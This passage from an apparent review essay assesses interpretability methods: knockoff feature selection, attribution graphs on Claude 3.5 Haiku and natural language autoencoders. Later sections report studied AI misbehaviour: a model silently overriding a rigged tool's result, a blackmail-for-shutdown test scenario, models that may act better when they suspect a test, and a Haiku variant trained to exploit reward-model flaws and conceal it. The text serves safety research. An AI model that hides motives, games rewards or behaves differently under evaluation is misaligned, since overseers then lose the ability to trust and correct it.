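Researchers also search thousands of features for ones related to a particular task. If none of 32,768 features were related to the sentiment of a film review, about 1,600 would still pass if each were tested separately at the usual 5% level. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) addresses this problem by adapting knockoffs, a statistical method that limits the expected share of false discoveries.

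A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same relations to the other features as the original, but the program creates it without looking at the sentiment labels, so it has no information about sentiment beyond what the real features contain. If the features were all independent, a knockoff could simply be a fresh random draw with the same distribution. Enkhbayar applied the method to 4,096 film review sentences and an autoencoder for the smallest Pythia model:

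1. Keep the 512 features with the highest average activation, since the method needs more sentences than features.
2. Generate a knockoff for each feature, using the average and correlations of the real ones.
3. Train a classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 features and knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
4. For each feature j, calculate Wⱼ = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|.
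5. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1, and select the features with W ≥ t.

The last step works because a feature that adds no information is interchangeable with its knockoff, so the feature's W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates how many uninformative features have W above t. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The ratio stays under 0.1 only if at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower.

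The 10% limit is an average over many repetitions of the procedure, so it does not guarantee that at most 13 of these 129 are false. The limit also depends on the knockoffs imitating the features properly. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but autoencoder features are often exactly zero and never negative. Enkhbayar states in the introduction that the method needs no assumption of normality, which is too strong a claim for this version.

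The paper also describes the other 75% of features as noise or spurious correlations, but some may represent something other than sentiment, and others may be too weakly related to sentiment to detect with this sample. The paper interprets the features with the most negative W as misleading patterns, although the method relies on some features having a negative W by chance.

In this paper, a feature is "real" if it adds information about sentiment. An untrained network could easily have a feature for the token "terrible", and selecting it with the knockoff procedure would be correct.

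## Case studies of how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches an answer

To explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers need to know which features affect which others, as well as what each feature represents. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced these effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model. Their main evidence is a set of case studies, most of which follow one prompt or a few similar prompts through the model. They selected cases in which the method had worked, and call them "existence proofs".

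### From one prompt to a diagram

A language model alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each token using many neurons. Because the neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers built a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of the neurons.

The features belong to a cross-layer transcoder. Each one reads the activations at one layer, as a feature in a sparse autoencoder does, but it then helps to predict the MLP output of that layer and every later layer:

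ŷ(ℓ) = Σ (from k = 1 to ℓ) W(k→ℓ) a(k)

Here a(k) lists the feature activations at layer k, W(k→ℓ) holds the weights from those features to layer ℓ, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output. Training reduces the prediction error plus a sparsity penalty.

The copy is only approximate. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, reports a normalised error of 21.7% for the copy of Haiku. The best copy of a smaller research model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts, which left out the easiest ones. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the copy by adding the missing part of each output as an "error node", which nobody can interpret, and fixing the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it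 may still compute that output differently.

An attribution graph maps the corrected copy's calculation. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the likely outputs. Each arrow from a source s to a target t has a strength:

effect of s on t = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection on this prompt. With attention fixed, the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. It contributes 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.5 and an error node 0.5, the total is 4, and half of it comes from "Texas".

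Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A program prunes the graph to the parts that most influence the output, typically removing nine in ten nodes and losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then read text that activates the remaining features, label the features, and group those that play a similar role. In a prompt about an acronym, for instance, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered. No automatic method produced all the groups the researchers needed. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent the groups are and left readers to judge.

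Labels based on examples were unreliable even for arithmetic. For addition, the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found many mistakes in the labels they had written from ordinary text. They had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5" because of the numbers that followed the places where it was active. It responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which is only one of the ways to get a sum ending in 5. Few other concepts can be checked this completely.

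In the last step, the researchers intervene in the original model. They suppress a group of features, usually by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values, and compare the effects with the graph.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku correctly completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out the state first and then the capital, or it might have memorised the whole association from similar sentences.

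In the graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" promote a group labelled "say a capital". Both routes lead to "say Austin". The graph also has direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, which form a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

If the graph is right, suppressing the Dallas group should weaken "Texas" and "say Austin" but not "say a capital". Suppressing the "capital" group should weaken "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues observed both patterns. The answers also changed sensibly, to other state capitals when the Dallas group was suppressed and to completions that weren't capitals when "say a capital" was suppressed.

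The researchers then traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of features for California. When they suppressed the Texas group on the Dallas prompt and turned on the California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is the best evidence in this case. Suppressing features might change an answer by disrupting the model, but disruption would be very unlikely to produce the capital that the graph implied. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin can't explain "Sacramento" either, so the model must be able to use a representation of the state to find the capital. The swap doesn't measure how much the original answer depended on the representation of Texas and how much on the shortcut.

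### A rhyme at the line break

The second case is a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line-break token, before Haiku had begun the second line. They had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons such as "like a", which leads up to "starving rabbit", and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed that wording too.

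To test where the intervention works, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and turned on a "green" feature from another poem, trying one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. The other positions serve as a control, because if the "green" feature made the word "green" more likely wherever it was active, steering there should also have had some effect.

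That test used a single poem. The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. Because the sample was random, this figure can show how common something is, but only how often steering works. Some of the successes didn't rhyme. For example, after a first line ending in "Claude", the model wrote "Who loved to chat like a rabbit".

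When they did not interfere with Haiku, the researchers found features for planned rhyme words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word, or the model may not have planned one.

### Which precautions guard against which errors

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is a reason not to treat the published diagrams as typical. The figure is only a rough guide, because the researchers chose the prompts and decided what counted as satisfying.

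They also call their examples a biased sample, shaped by the limits of their tools. Ameisen and colleagues show that the method can't explain how a model decides which earlier words to use, because it fixes the attention patterns. If a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not how the model found it. For a disguised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. A larger number of successful cases would not correct the bias, because behaviour that depends on attention would still be missing.

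The researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't change a label to fit a result. For example, if suppressing the "Texas" group had changed only the name of the city and left the model talking about Texas, someone free to relabel the group "Austin" afterwards could still have reported a success. The researchers also tried to run these experiments only after choosing a case, so that a good result wouldn't be the reason for choosing it.

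Neither precaution applies to choices made during the interventions. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. This makes effects look larger than they would at a layer chosen in advance, though it can't easily explain an answer as specific as "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues disclose that some effects of suppressing a group of features do not test the graph. When they suppress a group up to a certain layer, they hold the activations before that layer at calculated values. Changes in features within that range are guaranteed to match the direct effects in the graph, because both come from the same arithmetic. If the "Texas" features lie in that range, a drop in their activation after suppressing "Dallas" adds no evidence for the graph. Features in later layers and the model's answer can differ from what the graph predicts, so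 the researchers regard the effect on the answer as the most important check.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared graphs with interventions across pairs of features. The graph's measure of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of switching off the first. When they disturbed the corrected copy and the original model in the same way, the results were similar one layer later (a cosine of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over further layers, so short links in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

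### The microscope argument

Lindsey and colleagues argue that qualitative investigations are the best way to judge a method, just as a microscope's usefulness depends on the discoveries it makes possible. Training may produce mechanisms that nobody anticipates, so the hard part is thinking of a hypothesis. Once someone has one, they can test it with a simpler tool such as a linear probe, a classifier trained on the model's activations. The researchers report that a trained reader with a good graph can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes. The couplet supports their argument, since the graph led them away from the explanation they had expected.

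The usual scores for these tools are also poor measures of whether they work. In the tests on artificial data, an autoencoder could reconstruct its input fairly well and still miss most of the true directions. A finding that lets researchers correctly predict "Sacramento" is better evidence that a tool works than a low reconstruction error.

Discoveries are a fair test of a tool only if its failures count too, and here the people who built the tool also chose which discoveries to show. Lindsey and colleagues say the cases revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, but they call this judgment subjective and note that they didn't preregister hypotheses or make a blinded comparison.

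The more serious objection is that people take evidence that a mechanism exists as evidence that it is common. This happens in the paper itself, where the introduction states that Haiku "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps". A little later, the researchers write that they suspect similar mechanisms operate beyond their examples but "cannot guarantee it". The case studies support only the second statement.

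The microscope analogy encourages this mistake. A biologist who has examined one red blood cell can reasonably expect the next to look similar, but the graph for one prompt may tell us little about the next prompt. In a joint post by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. The researchers also argue that existing microscopes are good enough to answer many important questions. That is reasonable for questions about whether a mechanism exists, but a safety audit has to establish that a dangerous mechanism is absent, and according to the original paper, the method could easily miss one.

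Researchers can use the same features to measure how common something is. To test whether Haiku represents meaning in a way that languages share, Lindsey and colleagues measured how many features were active on both a paragraph and its translation, and compared this with unrelated paragraphs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) returned to the result because the overlap grew with the length of the text. The team favoured the explanation that the model builds up a richer representation as it reads, partly because the original findings had matched their intuitions, but stray activations could also have been inflating the score. They compared the first and last sentences of English paragraphs with their French counterparts, which kept the average length the same. The last sentences overlapped more, whereas for unrelated sentences the first ones did. Both results fit the favoured explanation,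 though the comparison could have contradicted it.

### The same cases in open models

Researchers have repeated the work on open models, and the Dallas result replicated well. According to the joint post by Lindsey and colleagues, the small model Gemma 2 2B also activated features for Texas and then for saying "Austin", alongside shortcuts from Dallas.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a similar route in Llama 3.1 8B using the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder. Their program picked out 257 neurons, and they selected 23 of them with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in Haiku. The researchers already knew the six groups when they selected the neurons, so steering is better evidence than this match. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's answer in ways that fitted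 their labels. On 50 questions about state capitals, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of the capital in most cases.

Another test is to apply the method to behavior that researchers have already explained. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* used it to study how GPT-2 continues a date range such as "from 1711 to 17" with a larger number. The transcoder found relevant structure, but it appeared to divide the calculation differently from the earlier explanation. A graph may therefore identify a real mechanism but describe its parts in a way that depends on the tool.

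The evidence for the rhyme case is more mixed. Anthropic researchers later repeated the study with another method, plain-English descriptions of activations. But Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, object that the original evidence consists of a few "persuasive examples" from one closed model. They steered 23 open models from one rhyme sound to another. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all of them, but steering at the line break had a marked effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

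Changing the activation at the first line's last word gives weaker evidence of planning. A model that improvises could use that word only when it reaches the end of the second line, and the intervention would still change its rhyme. Maar and colleagues therefore removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words of the second line had to some extent set up the rhyme.

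*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) applied a stricter test to Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. It counts something as planning only if a representation of a later word both causes that word and shapes the words before it. The largest model met this standard on a simple task. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it used features for "accountant" to choose "an" rather than "a". Boosting such features also helped smaller models that had chosen wrongly, while boosting random features didn't.

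In couplets, steering the larger models towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time. But the second lines written under steering did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original lines did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models often identify a rhyme early but rarely write towards it. Maar and colleagues, whose sample also included Qwen 3 models, are more positive, partly because they count any preparation above chance.

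Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated what a model encodes at the line break from what it uses. They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activation there. They then replaced that activation with one from a prompt with a different rhyme and checked whether the second line switched to the new rhyme. These are the results for the largest model they tested in each family:

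| Model | Can a probe find the rhyme at the line break? | Does replacing the activation there change the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | Yes, in up to 63% of samples |
| Qwen 3 32B | Yes | Almost never |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | Almost never |

The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a confidence interval of 48% to 78%, but the contrast with Qwen and Llama is clear. In both of those models, the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line throughout. Size can't fully explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma. Someone who only read the activations at Llama's line break would have found the rhyme there and could easily have reported a plan that the model doesn't use.

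## Plain-English descriptions of Claude's activations

A linear probe detects only what its designer trained it to detect, and an attribution graph leaves researchers with many features to label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid both problems by having a language model describe a whole activation in ordinary English. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Researchers no longer have to infer what an activation represents from a list of examples, but they still have to check whether the description is true.

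### Training on the round trip

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study, which is called the target. The verbalizer receives one activation h, from one layer of the target at one token. The program inserts h into the verbalizer's prompt where the embedding of a word would normally go, and the verbalizer writes a description z of four or five short passages. The reconstructor receives only z and turns it back into an activation, AR(z). Training reduces the error of this round trip:

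loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), a measure also used for sparse autoencoders. If always returning the mean activation gives an average error of 0.5, and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a small error. Training couldn't start this way from unmodified copies of the target, because they had never received an activation in place of a word and produced nonsense. The researchers therefore gave both models a warm start, using summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 of what a language model would probably be "thinking" at the point where a snippet of text broke off. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor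 learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study.

Nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from its style prevent this. To check whether the two models were using a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only a little, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

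The reconstruction loss doesn't require a description to be true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a description that makes two claims, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. Replacing the second with a false purpose, such as guessing the reader's social class, would change the loss only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. A low error shows that a description identifies an activation, but the description may still be wrong about what the activation does.

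### Russian answers and a rigged calculator

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies by other means. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then counted mentions of each language in the descriptions for five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each transcript, the descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the answer, starting long before the answer began, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

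This early fixation made the researchers suspect a fault in the training data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, training would have rewarded the model for guessing a user's "real" language. The researchers later found such data.

The discovery is good evidence for the hypothesis, although retraining the model without the faulty data would be a more direct test. It is weaker evidence for the method, because the behaviour alone might have suggested the same hypothesis. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. Opus 4.1 put the faulty data first in nine attempts out of ten. Opus 4.5 put it first in three and among its top three in six. Karvonen and colleagues knew the cause when they wrote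 the description, which may have helped the models.

In the other case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then returned to that answer. An attribution graph, which doesn't involve the verbalizer, supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than a feature for 92 at the tool's output did.

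The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The graph can't confirm this part of the reading, because it shows where 491 came from, and that would be the same whether the model trusted its own arithmetic or meant to mislead the user.

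### From rabbit to mouse

The researchers also returned to the couplet about the carrot, this time with Opus 4.6. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference:

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

They then added this direction to the model's activation at the line break, with α setting the strength:

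h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the other lines were broken, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where the original rhyme study had located the plan.

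Since the edit inserted the word "mouse", the steering may simply have made that word more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which the edit didn't contain the answer. A system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with steering along a random direction. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

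Šekrst and Geld accept that the steered activation affects the answer, but they doubt that this makes it a belief about rewards. The direction may work like an extra line in the prompt stating that even numbers lose points. Another difficulty is that the researchers supplied the new words themselves, and the reconstructor can turn any sentence into an activation. An easy test would be to make the same substitutions in a description of some unrelated activation. If they steered the poem equally well, the success with the original description would be little evidence that it was true.

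### Invented details

Anyone can check a description's claims about the text the target was reading, and many of these claims are false. One description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Such inventions are called confabulations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims from its descriptions and judge whether each was true. Claims about themes, such as a passage being about records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, were true more often than claims about specific details, such as quotations. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, the NLA's description of the Korean passage mentioned a historical chronicle that fitted the subject but wasn't in the passage. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training,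 while the FVE rose.

Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to whatever recurs. This is sensible, but descriptions that agree are not independent evidence, because neighbouring activations encode much of the same context and a verbalizer can repeat the same error at every token.

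Training surprisingly didn't reduce the false claims. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, so training should have favored true claims. But the effect was noisy, and deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld argue that this would be expected if claims help reconstruction by being close to the subject, and truth matters only because true claims are usually the closest.

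An independent experiment supports this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used a published NLA for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and measured how close the reconstruction from each description came to the real activation. The right description gave a closer reconstruction than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when another language model changed a single claim in the right description, for instance from "trademark" to "copyright", the original did better than the altered version only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, which is compatible with chance.

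Denamganaï's test may be too harsh, because it assumes that the original description is true. Since NLAs invent details, some of the comparisons may have been between two false claims, and there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to favor either. The experiment still shows that a nearly perfect ability to tell activations apart can coexist with very little ability to tell true details from false ones.

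Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried rewarding the verbalizer for true claims and penalising it for false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. One described a passage about a university's Korean language programme as an academic event "likely" in a "university setting". Adding the reward only for a short final phase made the claims considerably more accurate with much less loss of detail. However, the judge could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation, so claims about the model's inner state were neither rewarded nor penalised.

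All these findings concern only what the target was reading. Nobody has measured how often an NLA is wrong about what the target was doing with that input.

### A suspicion that nobody can observe

Developers most need NLAs for claims they can't check against the text. A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. Claude sometimes writes that it suspects a test. In one scenario, it learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer, and the transcript never mentioned a test, but one of the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

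There is no record of what the model really suspected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked how a good measure of suspicion should move when they changed the conditions. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated a description for each, and had a language model grade the descriptions. A transcript counted as aware if the grader found signs of awareness in any of the 50. They made three predictions:

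- **Tests should score higher than real use.** The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic gives figures of 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.
- **Steering should move the score.** The researchers steered the model towards or away from a direction for being tested. The score rose or fell as predicted on all six evaluations where they tried both.
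- **More realistic prompts should lower the score.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations, turning an exam question in chemistry, for example, into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The score was lower or unchanged on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97%. This is good evidence that the automatic grades match the researchers' reading of the descriptions, but it isn't evidence about whether the descriptions were true.

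The controls from real use included 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The method flagged two, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions were reasonable. The researchers take this 4% as a rough noise floor. With only 50 transcripts, though, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, so a score just above 5% means little. Rare errors also add up, because one flagged token out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the verbalizer wrongly mentioned a test at one token in a thousand, the method would flag about 5% of all transcripts.

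The predictions could have failed, so their success is evidence that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that the difference need not be suspicion. An activation that encoded artificial wording or benchmark format would respond to the same changes. Some flagged descriptions fit this alternative well, such as one with the phrase "consistent with swebench task format". A better test would use stilted but genuine prompts, such as homework questions that real users paste in. If the score stayed low on these, format alone would be a poor explanation.

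The steering result is also weaker than it looks. The researchers obtained the direction by comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a matched control. They then added the direction at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer may simply have described what they added.

On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which Claude openly wrote about its suspicion. This is partly because the measure samples only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand. But the descriptions showed no sign of suspicion even right next to the words where Claude voiced it. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model suspects nothing. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, and they don't interpret a score of 20% as a 20% degree of belief.

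### Could the text alone explain it?

An activation encodes much of the text that led to it. A verbalizer could recover the gist, reason about it as any language model would, and write a plausible description containing nothing a reader of the transcript couldn't have worked out. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues first made this objection in 2025, before Anthropic published its method, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026). They call information privileged if it is available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

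They tested two earlier methods, Patchscopes and LIT, which have a language model answer questions about activations. A typical question asks for the currency of a country named in the text. For comparison, they gave the same language model the text and the question but no activations. These are the average shares of correct answers over six kinds of question:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
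|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A good score on these questions is therefore no evidence that a method reads anything privileged.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the verbalizer's answers came from the target's activations or from the verbalizer's own training. They trained a target on biographies of imaginary people with imaginary countries, foods and games. Verbalizers that weren't trained on the biographies answered none of the questions about them correctly. This result alone might mean that the activations didn't contain the answers in a usable form. But when the researchers trained the verbalizer on the biographies and not the target, LIT gave the right answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. A faithful description of the target's activations could not have contained those facts,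 so they came from the verbalizer.

Unlike these methods, NLAs aren't given a question, which removes one source of hints. But the verbalizer is still a full language model with its own knowledge, so the objection has to be considered separately for each result.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs on five tasks with known answers, and the scores improved during training. These results don't answer the objection because, as the researchers acknowledge, a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five. They use the tasks only to compare NLAs with one another. Two of the checks on evaluation awareness don't answer the objection either. Tests are worded differently from real conversations, and the realistic prompts are worded differently from the originals, so a model that saw only the text would probably have shown the predicted changes too. Steering doesn't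 change the prompt, but it has the problem of the added direction.

The Russian case is stronger evidence, because the prompt gave little reason to expect Russian and the descriptions named the language the model went on to use. But Anthropic typically builds its NLAs from early versions of the same Claude models. If the verbalizer also learned from the faulty data, it could have developed the same fixation and named Russian after recovering only the English text from the activation. In the rigged-tool case, the verbalizer could easily have worked out 491 itself, and only the attribution graph shows that the target used its own earlier answer.

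A similar doubt affects Anthropic's auditing game. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The model learned about the flaws from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. An automated auditor with an NLA, but without the training data, discovered the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, against less than 3% with other tools. Some descriptions named the Oxford study in response to unrelated prompts, so the prompts can't have been the source. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model and had the same knowledge, so it could have supplied the name itself. The best evidence that the activations mattered is that NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models.

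### Tests since May 2026

Models with a secret word provide a much cleaner test. Researchers fine-tune a model to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without using it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (September 2026) applied NLAs to such models without retraining the NLAs. It reports that three models with different secrets, all given the same text, led to three different descriptions. The verbalizer was not given any of the secrets, so the difference must have come from the activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used NLAs to describe the difference between the activations of a secret-word model and those of the original model. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

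These results answer Li and colleagues' objection, but only for a kind of secret that is unusually easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning leaves a concept in the activations that is unrelated to the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

The researchers tested NLAs on natural behaviours. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They collected 1,294 claims about Gemma, some true and some false, each stating that a particular change to a prompt would greatly change how often a behaviour occurred. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how likely each claim was to be true, using either the transcript alone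 or the transcript and an NLA.

Neither the NLA nor sparse autoencoders helped. With the NLA, the AUC was 0.012 lower than with the transcript alone, a difference within the margin of error. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the NLA's outputs explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the true claims. Three of the study's four authors had also worked on the original NLA study, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain the result. The result applies to NLAs for open models, and a single activation may not contain enough information to predict how a model would respond to a different prompt.

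Bazzani and Mossing (Mossing also worked on the original study) found a case between these extremes. They asked Qwen3 8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than with the text itself. The descriptions contained information that the model encoded but couldn't report when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen did with either, so the descriptions had an advantage only over a weak reader of the text.

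They also tracked the scores through training. All improved early on, but the scores for dating books and for naming a plausible method behind the model's answer to a maths problem later fell, even as the reconstructions kept improving. A developer who chose the NLA with the highest FVE would have chosen one that was worse at both tasks than an earlier version.

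## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to run an inspection

In each of the eight cases, people or language models looked at a small part of what a model had learned and decided what it meant. The table compares the precautions they took. Its last column refers to the four questions to ask of any reading: whether readers agree, whether the pattern holds beyond the examples, whether training created it, and whether the model uses it.

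| Case | Who chose the examples | Blind raters | Null comparison | Held-out examples | Intervention | Question addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic models | A program, at random | Yes | Guessing only | Documents, in a later test | Not needed | Agreement |
| Maps of embeddings | Researchers | Only in lineups | One continuous cloud | Altered or redrawn data | None | Beyond the examples |
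| Image units | A program, mostly from random units | Yes | No pictures, or uninformative ones | New photographs, mostly extreme ones | On the picture, rarely on the network | Beyond the examples |
| BERT neurons | A program, from random neurons | Yes, but they knew the corpus | Random sentences and directions | Other corpora | None | Beyond the examples |
| Arabic and bridge features | Researchers, plus one random sample | One rater, on the random sample | Neurons | Large samples of text | Yes | Use by the model |
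| Automated labels | A program, at random | Language models | Untrained networks | Same corpus | In one study | Created by training |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Researchers | No | Other positions in a poem | 25 random poems | Yes | Use by the model |
| Descriptions of activations | Researchers, plus random tokens | Language models, mostly | Ordinary conversations | Models with a secret word | Yes | Use, in part |

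Nobody took any one piece of learned structure through every column. Sparse autoencoder features came closest, but researchers hand-picked the features they steered. One researcher rated a random sample of features blind, but that sample did not get the same detailed experiments.

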